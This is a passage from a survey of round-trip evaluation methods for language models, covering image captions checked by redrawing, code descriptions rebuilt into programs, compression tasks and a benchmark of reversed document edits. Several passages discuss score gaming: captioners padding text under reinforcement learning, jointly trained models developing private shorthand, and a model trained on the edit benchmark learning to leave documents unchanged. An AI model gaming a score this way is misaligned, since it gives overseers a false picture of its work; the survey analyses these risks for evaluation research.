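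The main safeguard is that the generator is frozen, so it can't learn a new convention together with the captioner. In *Leveraging Unpaired Data for Vision-Language Generative Models via Cycle Consistency*, Li, Bhardwaj and colleagues instead trained the two together and relied on about 3 million pictures with matching text to keep the words' ordinary meanings. Even with a frozen generator, the captioner can still learn which words the generator responds to best, just as a model trained to describe another model's activations to a frozen reader could learn which words that reader responds to best. The penalty for moving away from the original captioner limits the captioner's drift, because the original wrote normal English.

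The captions that Krestenitis and colleagues publish are still normal prose, so the training hasn't produced keyword lists, but it hasn't removed padding either. One description of a coral reef ends by noting that "the snorkeler's presence adds a human element to the scene", which adds nothing for an image generator to draw. Caption length barely changed for the 2B and 7B models. It rose by 13% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had the largest gains in the table, so extra length may explain part of its improvement. Nobody tested whether people found the new captions more useful.

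Errors can also go undetected when a caption is too long for the image generator. Bahng and colleagues kept captions to 77 tokens because their generator accepted no more, while CycleCap's captions average between 180 and 385 tokens on CompreCap. If CycleCap's generator ignored the ends of long captions during training, false details there were not penalized.

Other developers have changed the reward. *CapRL++* (2026) rewards a caption when a model correctly answers multiple-choice questions about the picture from the caption alone. It reports that captions grew longer and more repetitive under this reward until its developers added a length control. *CCCaption* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has caused severe hallucinations in captioning, and it rewards correctness separately from completeness. A separate correctness check would catch the kitchen caption's mistake about the stove,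 which redrawing mostly misses.

### What generators draw unreliably

A caption gets no credit for a correct detail that the generator can't draw. Large numbers are the clearest example. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026), people counted the objects in 3,088 generated pictures. When the request was for two to eight objects, generators usually drew more when asked for more. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a close relative of CycleCap's reader, stopped following the number soon after ten. Asked for anything from 12 to 30 objects, it typically drew between four and nine and was exactly right 4% of the time. FLUX.1-dev, which gave CycleCap its best results as a reader, was never exactly right in that range. Changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" changed the count about as much as a new random starting point did, and in no consistent direction. Redrawing with these models therefore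 can't show whether a caption should say 12 chairs or 25. CycleCap did raise one captioner's object-counting score from 60.7% to 65.1%, perhaps because everyday photographs usually contain only a few of each object.

Commercial generators have similar trouble. *NumBench* (2026) found that a request for 51 raccoons often produced far fewer. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked for simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, stating the total number of objects and one further requirement. Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image met both in 85% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in 58%. Ignoring the total raised these figures to 89% and 83%, so most of GPT-Image-2's failures came from getting the total wrong. With six further requirements, Gemini succeeded 20% of the time and GPT-Image-2 never did. These tests used low-cost settings, and OpenAI has since released a newer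 generator (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), so the best current results are probably higher.

*DynEval* (2026) rates modern generators as strong on standard spatial relations but weak on unusual camera angles and exact text. They do worse when a relation has to hold for a whole group. On requirements such as "every cube has a sphere behind it", Gemini succeeded 67% of the time and GPT-Image-2 20%. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026), older generators such as SDXL often produced unrecognisable characters when given 64 words to copy, while newer ones usually produced clear text. If the generator misspells a shop sign, a caption that quotes the sign correctly may still score lower than one that doesn't mention it.

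An automatic comparison may miss errors in the redrawn picture. Abraham and colleagues found that a version of CLIP gave almost identical scores to pictures that met the requirements and pictures that broke them. Their test compared pictures with text, so it only suggests that comparisons between two pictures may have the same problem. They also included 129 self-contradictory descriptions and told the generators to return an empty scene for these. Gemini did so for 23% of them, and the other models almost never did. A self-contradictory caption will therefore usually get a plausible redrawing.

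Where a caption leaves out a detail, the generator draws whatever is typical, which is a form of reader repair. A vague caption can therefore score well if the kitchen is ordinary but badly if it is unusual. To correct for these guesses, a tester could adapt Allamanis and colleagues' control for code by redrawing from "a photo of a kitchen" and subtracting that score. If it were 0.50, the short caption above would have contributed 0.05 and the detailed false one 0.29, so the false caption would keep its large lead. To find out whether the stove affects the score at all, the tester would have to change only that detail in the caption and redraw from both versions several times.

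## Rewriting a program from its description

A tester can run a rewritten program and the original on the same inputs and compare what they return, whereas a redrawn picture can be judged only by how closely it resembles the original. Differences in wording don't matter, because two sorting functions may have hardly a line in common and still return the same list every time. Many software projects include unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the right result for a particular input, so the comparison often takes no extra work.

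Round-trip correctness, the measure that Allamanis and colleagues proposed, uses these tests as follows:

1. A model reads a few consecutive statements in a source file, along with the code around them, and describes them in at most 128 characters.
2. The tester deletes the statements and puts the description in their place as a "TODO" comment.
3. The model writes the code that the comment asks for.
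4. The tester runs the project's unit tests on the result.

The reconstruction score for a piece of code $x$ is then the share of attempts that pass:

$$\text{RTC}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N_f N_b} \sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \text{sim}(x, \hat{x}_{ij})$$

Here $N_f$ is the number of descriptions (three), $N_b$ is the number of programs written from each (one), and $\text{sim}$ is 1 if the program $\hat{x}_{ij}$ passes every test and 0 otherwise. The sampling settings let the descriptions vary a lot but the programs very little, so the result depends mainly on the description.

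In one example, the code updates some counts whenever a sliding window of recent items is full. Of three descriptions, one left out the condition that the window must be full, and another was wrong. The third led to a program that removed the oldest item from the window, whereas the original only looked at it. This program still passed, because a full window drops its oldest item when the next one arrives. A comparison of the two programs' text would have counted the difference as an error.

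### What the description contributes

Allamanis and colleagues first tried the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They removed each problem's original description and asked the model to describe the correct solution. The last column below shows the reader's score without a description, derived from the forward lift they report.

| Model | Usual HumanEval score | Round trip | Round trip without a description |
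|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

The correlation between the usual score and the round-trip score was 0.96 across all seven models tested, and also 0.96 on ARCADE, a set of data science problems. But the usual score measures how well a model writes code from a person's description, so the correlation mostly shows that the round trip tracks skill at writing code. The last column is more informative about the descriptions. Gemini Nano 2 would have got about four fifths of its score without a description, partly because the reader still sees function names such as "is_palindrome". For DeepSeekCoder, the description accounts for three quarters of the score.

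The method's main advantage is that it works on code nobody has turned into a benchmark. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects. Scores varied widely between projects: they were especially high for a collection of textbook algorithms, which a model may have memorized, and lowest for jedi, a library that analyses and autocompletes Python code. The average lift was 21.5 points for Gemini v1 Pro and 7.0 for Gemini Nano 2.

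The 128-character limit makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. The pieces of code were 32 to 384 characters long, so the shortest would have fit whole in the description. Allamanis and colleagues found that descriptions of short pieces often listed the individual operations instead of explaining their purpose.

Descriptions can also contain false statements that don't prevent an exact reconstruction. In a second version of the test, a model describes a code edit and then has to reproduce the edit from its description. One edit replaced a call to "Size()" with "Length()", which a human reviewer had suggested because "Size" could be mistaken for a size in bytes. In one description, the model instead claimed that the change would make the code work better across versions of the Go programming language. Nothing in the edit supports that claim, but the description also included the old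 and new names, so the rebuilt edit matched exactly.

### A median function and its tests

Unit tests check only the inputs that somebody thought of. Suppose a project contains this function:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]
```

Suppose a median function returns the lower of the two middle values when a list has an even number of values. The writer describes it as "returns the median". The reader then writes the usual version, which averages the two.

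| Test list | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

If the tests include only lists of odd length, the round trip passes despite the omission. Adding the third list makes the round trip fail. The second list also has even length, but it doesn't expose the omission because its two middle values are equal. If half of all test lists exposed the omission, three randomly chosen tests would miss it one time in eight, and ten would miss it about one time in a thousand.

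Allamanis and colleagues checked that the tests depended on each piece of code by deleting the code and running the tests. They discarded the piece if every test still passed, which removed about 40% of their sample. This check is a useful minimum, but the function that computes a median would pass it even if all of its tests used lists of odd length, because deleting the function's body would make every test fail.

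A thorough set of tests misses far fewer errors. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, deliberately used faulty round trips to produce altered programs that good tests should catch. In one example, a function adds a space to the start of a comment unless it begins with certain punctuation marks. The description didn't list the marks, so the rewritten function checked for different ones.

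In one study, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 40 functions from real projects ten times each, and the results were run against tests that covered around 90% or more of the code. The comparison was stricter than an ordinary pass or fail because it also counted any difference in the values the tests examined. Of the 400 programs written from precise descriptions, about a third crashed and only eight were indistinguishable from the original, some of which may have been truly equivalent.

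The faulty rewrites also helped to choose tests. Four tests chosen to catch them found about 4.3 times as many real bugs as four chosen to catch conventional alterations, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. With more than about 42 tests, the conventional method found more bugs. At most, it found 74.5% of them, compared with 44.6% for the rewrites.

### Starting from a specification

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding et al., 2023) introduced a related test called IdentityChain, which starts one step earlier, with a specification in English. The model writes a program from the specification, describes that program, and writes a second program from the description. The tester can have it repeat the last two steps any number of times. The score is the share of test inputs for which each program and the next give identical output, including identical error messages.

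IdentityChain's consistency score doesn't require the first program to be correct. Suppose the specification asks for the lower of the two middle values in a list, but the model writes a function that averages them. It describes this function as "returns the median" and then writes the averaging version again. The two programs agree on every input, so the model counts as consistent even though both programs are wrong. Round-trip correctness would penalise this error if it started from a correct program and the tests included a list on which the two versions give different results. IdentityChain therefore also reports a stricter score, which requires the first program to pass its tests.

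Function names caused trouble here too. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong program under a meaningful name, then described what the name implied instead of what the code did. Min and colleagues therefore replaced every name with "func" after the first step. In the median example, most readers would write the averaging version from the name alone, so the description "returns the median" would have almost no lift unless the name were hidden, in which case the lift would be large.

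Scores fell as the chains got longer. On a version of HumanEval with extra tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar accuracy on the original problems (71.8% and 74.8%), but after five rounds GPT-3.5 was consistent on 50.3% of them and GPT-4 on 76.1%. Min and colleagues conclude that consistency is a different quality from accuracy, while Allamanis and colleagues stress that their own score closely follows accuracy. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in Min and colleagues' figures for those problems, the correlation between accuracy and consistency over one round is about 0.94. Individual models can still depart from the trend, as GPT-3.5 does.

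Min and colleagues also tested whether the score reflects the accuracy of the descriptions. People judged whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its programs, and their judgments correlated moderately (0.46) with the share of matching outputs. On the 117 problems where the first program was correct, the correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore, the best of the measures that compare a description with a reference text.

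One reason may be that the models often described a program correctly and then added a wrong example of its output. The human judges counted such a description as wrong, but a reader can follow the correct part and ignore the example. Other descriptions didn't say what the program does when a condition isn't met, such as returning −1 if a list contains no even number. As with the median, the tests catch the omission only if they include such a list.

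### Documentation that can replace a file

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) extended the method from short functions to whole files. Arman and Molybog wanted to know whether better documentation helps coding agents, models that edit files and run programs to complete a task. One model described a file, and another rebuilt it from the description, the surrounding project and a list of names the file had to provide. The score was the share of the original tests that the rebuilt file passed.

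A description could get a perfect score by quoting the whole file. To detect this, Arman and Molybog measured each description's density:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{tokens in the description}}{\text{tokens in the code}}$$

They used eleven files from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and the model Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are five of the results, each averaged over three runs:

| File | Lines of code | Density | Tests passed |
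|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 100% |
| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 63% |
| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 67% |
| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 18% |
| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0% |

The average over all eleven was 32%, and the correlation between density and the share of tests passed was 0.88. The only perfect score came from a description more than one and a half times as long as its file, so it hardly counts as a summary. The low scores are harder to interpret because the longest files had the sparsest descriptions but also the most code to get wrong. A single faulty import could also stop every test from running, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the description contained nothing useful.

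Memorisation could inflate the scores, because a model that has seen SymPy's source code might rebuild a file from memory. Arman and Molybog took their files from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI developers try to keep out of their training data, and found no verbatim recitation in the rebuilt files. SymPy itself is freely available online, so a model may have trained on it even if its developers excluded the benchmark. But another of Arman and Molybog's experiments suggests that memory didn't help much. When the model had to write the same files from only a bug report, it passed an average of 8% of the tests.

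They then used the round-trip score to improve the instructions for writing descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the procedure kept a new version if it raised

$$J = \text{average share of tests passed} - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{average length in words}}{300}$$

On two files not used in this process, the share of tests passed rose from 50% to 100%, and the descriptions got shorter. The final instructions require a description to include every import, every constant with its exact value and the step-by-step logic of each function, and to leave out overviews and the reasons for design decisions. A person new to the code would probably want those most, but a model can rebuild the file without them.

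This procedure changes the instructions but not the models, so the writer and reader can't develop a private shorthand by learning together. *BatCoder* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to describe code and to write code from descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues expected copying to arise in this situation. A good score after such training would be stronger evidence of understanding if an independent reader could also rebuild the code from the descriptions.

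Arman and Molybog mainly wanted to know whether the improved descriptions would help an agent fix real bugs. They did when the agent couldn't see the file it had to fix. Given only the bug report, the agent passed an average of 8% of the tests. It passed 21% when it also had an ordinary description of the file, and 71% when that description was written with the improved instructions.

The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the code, as it normally can. In the largest comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 33 of 58 bugs with the bug report alone and 29 with an added description of about 80 words. That difference could easily be chance, since the two conditions gave different results on only six bugs. Full-length descriptions may do harm. In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they reduced the bugs fixed from nine of 15 to four, apparently because they led the agent to rewrite files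 that needed only a small change.

A description that allows someone to rebuild a file mostly repeats the file's contents, but an agent that already has the file needs information that isn't in it. Arman and Molybog built a small example in which a program applies access rules in the order they arrive, although its designers intended some rules to take priority. An agent had to add a function that followed the intended policy. It failed all three attempts with the code alone and succeeded in all three with a description that stated the policy. Stating the policy would not raise the description's round-trip score and might lower it, because a program written to follow the policy would behave differently from the original.

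### Scoring summaries by the programs they produce

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, used round trips to grade individual summaries. A model receives a summary, the function's name and inputs, and any imports it needs, and writes the function again. In place of existing unit tests, SONAR generates a large set of inputs $T$ automatically and scores the summary by how often the original $x$ and the new version $\hat{x}$ agree:

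$$C = \frac{|\{t \in T : x(t) = \hat{x}(t)\}|}{|T|}$$

The summary "returns the median" would score about 0.5 if half of the generated lists exposed the difference. Round-trip correctness would give it either 0 or 1, depending on the project's tests.

SONAR also measures length and detail separately. To measure length, a model tries three times to shorten the summary, and the score depends on how much it can remove without changing the behaviour of the program written from the summary. To detect summaries that spell out the code line by line, three models each write three programs from the summary. If the nine programs are very similar, the summary probably specified too much. Varied programs can also result from a vague summary, so this score is useful only alongside the correctness score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries scored 0.88 for correctness but only 0.42 for conciseness, and they often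 listed the code's steps in order using words from the code.

To check the correctness score, Dristi and Dwyer compared pairs of summaries of the same function and chose the more accurate one. They agreed on 84 of 100 pairs, and SONAR gave the higher score to their choice in 96% of those. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the code and the summaries without running anything, did so in 60%. Across all three new measures, SONAR's agreement was 90% and Claude's was 72%. The 16 pairs they left out were probably the hardest, so agreement would be lower on an ordinary sample.

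Summaries with higher correctness scores were also more useful in several later tasks. Correctness had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a model could write a correct, faster version of the function from the summary, and 0.41 with whether it could write a correct Java version. But both tasks nearly repeat the test, since a model again has to write code from the summary. Writing checks for the function differs more from the test, and the correlation there was also 0.41. Correctness made no significant difference to finding matching code in a collection.

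Changing the model that rewrites the code had little effect. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B or OLMo-32B-Instruct in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlations with the original correctness scores were 0.89 and 0.88. This makes it unlikely that the scores depend on an encoding that only Gemini can interpret. It doesn't rule out reader repair, because all three models can infer what a function called "median" normally does. SONAR gives the reader that name and, unlike the method of Allamanis and colleagues, doesn't subtract what the reader could do without a summary. The summary "processes a list of values" might therefore score as well as "returns the median".

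### When programs disagree

All of these methods need an original program for comparison. Someone who asks a model for new code usually doesn't have one, but can ask for the same program several times. If two of the programs return different results for the same input, at least one must be wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement as a measure of error.

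Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two programs that a model writes independently for the same task, $X$ a random input and $f$ the correct function. The model's incoherence $I$ and error $E$ are

$$I = \Pr[P_1(X) \neq P_2(X)], \qquad E = \Pr[P_1(X) \neq f(X)]$$

The two programs can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, and each of these has probability $E$. Therefore

$$I \le E + E = 2E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \ge \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

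Suppose a model asked for a median function writes the averaging version 70% of the time and the lower-middle version 30% of the time. On lists where the two versions give different results, two sampled programs disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, so the error must be at least half that, or 0.21. The actual error is 0.3 if the user wanted the average and 0.7 if the user wanted the lower value. If the model always writes the averaging version, the programs never disagree and incoherence is zero, but the error is zero for the first user and 1 for the second. Agreement between the programs therefore doesn't show that they do what the user wanted.

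The bound assumes that each task has exactly one correct function. "Write a median function" arguably has two, so programs that disagree may both be correct because the request is ambiguous. A formal specification would remove the ambiguity, but writing one takes extra work.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. For each problem, they drew ten programs from each model and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. The programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval problems where a model made errors, and on 69% of such problems in MBPP. Errors on the remaining third went undetected because the programs gave the same wrong results, or at least did not disagree on the inputs tested. When the programs agreed, the average error was still 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all problems. Agreement is therefore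 some evidence that the programs are correct, but it does not guarantee it.

Drawing more programs made it possible to detect more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs detected 40% of the problems with errors, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%, though fifty took about five times as much computation as ten. Ranking the 16 models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their usual scores, with rank correlations of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP.

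The same idea could help explain why a round trip failed. Suppose ten programs written from "returns the median" all average the middle values, but the original does not. That would suggest that the description left out a detail and the reader filled the gap the same way each time. If the ten programs differ from one another, the description may be ambiguous or the reader unreliable, and a second reader could help tell which.

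## Decoding what was encoded and undoing document edits

Some conversions have an exact inverse. Unzipping a file restores it bit for bit, and a list of payments sorted by amount can be put back in date order. A model that does both steps correctly must return the original, so a failed round trip always means that something went wrong. In translation or captioning, a round trip can fail even when the Turkish sentence is correct or the caption is good, because either may properly leave out detail. A successful round trip is still ambiguous, even for a task simple enough to do by hand.

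### Run-length encoding on a short string

Run-length encoding is a simple way to compress text. It replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and the length of the run, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2". Suppose a model thinks the number means how many times the letter repeats after its first appearance, and so writes "a2b2c1". When it decodes this under the same misunderstanding, it adds one letter to each run and gets "aaabbbcc" back.

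| Encoding of "aaabbbcc" | Decoded by the model that wrote it | Decoded by a standard program |
|---|---|---|
| a3b3c2, correct | aaabbbcc | aaabbbcc |
| a2b2c1, counts only the repeats | aaabbbcc | aabbc |
| a1a2b3c2, splits the first run | aaabbbcc | aaabbbcc |
| aaabbbcc, not encoded at all | aaabbbcc | Error |

The standard program provides an independent check that catches the miscounted and unencoded versions. It misses "a1a2b3c2", which decodes correctly even though a proper encoder would never produce it. Catching that mistake requires comparing the intermediate string with the correct encoding, which a few lines of code can produce for any input.

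### Working through compression programs

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, introduced RoundTripCodeEval, a benchmark that checks the intermediate in this way. A model receives a Python function and some data and has to work out the result without running anything. There are four tasks:

1. Encode a string, given the encoding function.
2. Decode a string, given only the encoding function.
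3. Encode a string, given only the decoding function.
4. Decode a string, given the decoding function.

The benchmark uses run-length encoding and three harder methods. LZW replaces recurring pieces of text with numbers from a dictionary it builds as it goes. Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes. Arithmetic coding turns the whole string into a single number between 0 and 1. The 250 inputs include keyboard sequences, server logs, configuration files and small tables. They range from a few characters to several hundred.

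An answer normally has to match the correct one exactly. These are the results for QwQ-32B, the strongest of the 15 models, as the percentage of inputs it got right at least once in five attempts:

| Method | Encode, given encoder | Encode, given decoder | Decode, given decoder | Decode, given encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
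| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman | 0 | 0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

All 15 models were open and had between 1 and 33 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored close to zero on most tasks.

Oddly, QwQ-32B usually did better when it had to invert the function it was given than when it could follow it directly. Maveli and colleagues suggest that inverting the decoder is easier than following the encoder. That could explain the encoding scores but not the decoding scores, because the model also decoded better when given the encoder. These are textbook algorithms, and a model that recognises one may remember how to run it in both directions. Inverting an unpublished function would better test whether the model can reason backward from code.

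The arithmetic coding scores have a different problem, because the benchmark accepts any encoding within 0.001 of the right number. The method narrows an interval with each character and returns the midpoint of the final interval. "QWERTYUIOP" has ten different letters plus an end marker, so each letter narrows the interval to an eleventh of its width. After three letters it is $1/11^3 \approx 0.00075$ wide. A model that encodes "QWE" correctly and then picks any number in the remaining interval is therefore marked correct, while decoding requires all ten letters.

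For long strings, the encoder returns an ordinary Python number whose 53 bits of precision can't distinguish all the ways of ordering the characters in a 100-character log line, so even a perfect model couldn't always decode it. The drop from 27.6% to 2.3% is therefore poor evidence about the model, and the run-length and LZW results deserve more weight. The run-length decoding scores may still be somewhat low, because the published prompt asks for a list of character counts when the correct answer is a string.

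Maveli and colleagues conclude that models often succeed in each direction separately but fail the combined round trip, but their tables don't include a combined score. QwQ-32B correctly encoded 57.6% of the strings with run-length encoding and decoded 53.2%, so it could have succeeded in both directions on anywhere from 10.8% to 53.2% of them. Each task also starts from correct data, so the model never has to decode its own encoding, and the scores can't be used to estimate how often a mistake like "a2b2c1" would cancel out.

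Self-correction helped a little. QwQ-32B criticised and revised its own answers for two rounds, and on arithmetic coding the first round produced most of the improvement. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct. A real user wouldn't know when to stop, so the model could go on to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Maveli and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on step-by-step explanations of correct runs. When given the matching function, the fine-tuned model scored 80.0% on run-length encoding and 76.5% on decoding. It scored 87.5% on encoding and 62.5% on decoding for LZW, and 78.6% and 30.8% for arithmetic coding. Huffman encoding stayed at zero, although decoding rose to 35.0%. The test sets seem to have been very small, since the two arithmetic coding scores correspond to 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 13. The training examples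 came from the benchmark's 250 inputs, excluding those that took too many steps, so the scores before and after training may not be comparable.

### Editing a document and reversing the edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses round trips to test models on office work, which rarely comes with a program that can produce the right answer. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

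Every edit comes as a pair of instructions. For a non-profit's ledger, one instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the other is to merge the files in date order. The model gets each instruction in a new session, so it can't remember the original, and neither instruction mentions reversing an edit. Where an edit would lose information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the instructions have the model record it in an extra file, whereas CycleGAN had to hide such details in its maps.

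Each domain has its own program for comparing the returned document with the original. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kg doesn't change the score. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes for these programs. When the two documents were of similar length, ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores.

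Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips together, each starting from the previous result, much as *ConsistencyChecker* does with translations. The final scores therefore cover 20 edits. These are the results for six of the 19 models, on a scale where 100 means that nothing was lost:

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
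| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and all 19 lost about half on average. Results after one round trip can be a poor predictor of results later in the chain. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

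### Where the losses fall

The proportion of the document that the top three models lost varied between round trips. A constant rate would have meant losing about 3% each time, since $0.752^{1/10} \approx 0.972$. Laban and colleagues count any drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. At least one occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's.

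Critical failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points per chain. Since 62% of its chains had none, the average loss was about 50 points in the chains that had any. All the smaller drops together lowered the score by only 3.0 points per chain. Most of its documents came back nearly intact and the rest were badly damaged, so few scored near the average of 80.9.

This makes a quick trial misleading. Gemini completed 93.5% of first round trips without a critical failure, so someone who tried it on one document would probably see nothing wrong.

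The damage is also getting harder to spot. For the domains where it made sense, Laban and colleagues counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after. With $c$ for the share of the expected number of items still present (at most 1) and $s$ for the score, they split the loss into

$$1 - s = \underbrace{(1 - c)}_{\text{deletion}} + \underbrace{(c - s)}_{\text{corruption}}$$

If a recipe comes back with nine of its ten ingredients and a score of 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 lost and corruption for the other 0.2. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Most of the Claude models' loss therefore came from corruption, which is harder to notice than deletion.

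Variety in the edits matters more than the number of round trips. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 66.9 when it cycled through different edits on the same documents. Laban and colleagues think each kind of edit introduces its own errors. Whatever survives an edit once will probably survive it again, which is also a reason to be careful with tests that repeat a single translation. In longer chains of varied edits, scores kept falling but more slowly, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 72.9 after ten round trips to 58.7 after fifty.

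### Domains, document length and tools

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after ten round trips. Seventeen of the 19 models were ready for Python code, the only domain for which most models were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday documents such as calendars. Edits that reorganised the whole document, like splitting the ledger, were harder than local changes, though the type of edit explained very little of the variation.

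Scores were lower on longer documents, and the gap grew over repeated round trips. In a test on five domains, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000 tokens after one round trip. After ten, its scores were 91.4 and 59.9. The main test also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary documents, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

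The final scores of four OpenAI models fell by an average of 6 points when they had tools to read and write files and run Python. GPT-5.4 lost 3 points and GPT-4.1 lost 9. The models often wrote out the new files themselves instead of using code, although a program can move a thousand ledger entries without retyping them. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%. The setup was basic, so this is weak evidence about well-designed agents.

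The same method gave much lower scores for pictures. Nine image generators edited six photographs and reversed the edits, and the best scored 30.4 after ten round trips. The gap is partly due to the scoring, which depends heavily on matching pixels and would penalise a small shift in position that no viewer would mind.

### A model that does nothing

A model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would get a reconstruction score of 100, higher than a model that attempted the edits and made one mistake.

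To check whether models had attempted the edits, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 of them, sampled from all the models and the full range of scores. It classified 93.8% as attempting all or part of the instruction and 3.0% as unchanged, empty or unrelated to the task. The forward edits were also designed so that none merely adds material, because a model could reverse such an edit by deleting the addition. In the test with tools, a model also had to write something before it could finish.

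This is good evidence that the models didn't get high scores by skipping the edits. Partial edits are a bigger concern. GPT-5.4 judged that 16.7% of the edits were only partly done. Among edits in round trips that scored 98 or more, the share was 9.5%. A partial edit is usually easier to undo, so Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be slightly too high.

GPT-5.4 judged only whether a model had attempted the edit, not whether the result was right. Suppose a model splits the ledger and puts a hotel bill in the file for meals. Merging the files by date returns the bill to its proper place, and the round trip scores 100. The only error was which file the bill was in, and merging discards that information, so finding the error would require looking at the split files. Laban and colleagues assume that errors will rarely cancel because the second step would have to make exactly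 the opposite mistake, but in this example the second step makes no mistake. They do say that the score measures how well content survives, not the quality of any single edit.

The low rate of idleness also applies only to models not trained on this score. Laban and colleagues suggest using the benchmark for training, but warn that a model could learn to leave documents unchanged or attach a copy of the original. They therefore recommend also rewarding the model for following the instruction.

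### Microsoft's clarification

The paper's three researchers responded to the attention it received with a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for work with little human checking between steps. It doesn't measure whether a model completes its tasks or satisfies its users, and they don't regard it as an argument against using AI at work.

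The note gives the loss for strong models as 19% to 34%, which is consistent with the paper's figure of 25%. The paper's figure is an average for the top three models, while the note's range matches the scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro down to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a final score of 66.0. For Python, the average loss was under 1%.

Microsoft Research also argues that commercial products can reduce these errors with repeated checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, particularly for large deletions, which a count of entries would catch. But the note contains no measurements of such products, and the tools in the original experiment made the results worse.

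The newest version tested dates from March 2026, and newer models probably lose less. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, whose tested versions came out 16 months apart. Better models may still fail in the same uneven way, because critical failures caused more than 80% of the losses even for the strongest models tested.

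## Round trips between different models

A model that reads its own text can rely on conventions that no other reader shares. Giving the text to a different model tests whether others can recover the information from it, though the result depends heavily on whether the two models were trained together. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both steps of their code tests to avoid what they called the "communication chasm" between models.

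### Agents that agreed about noise

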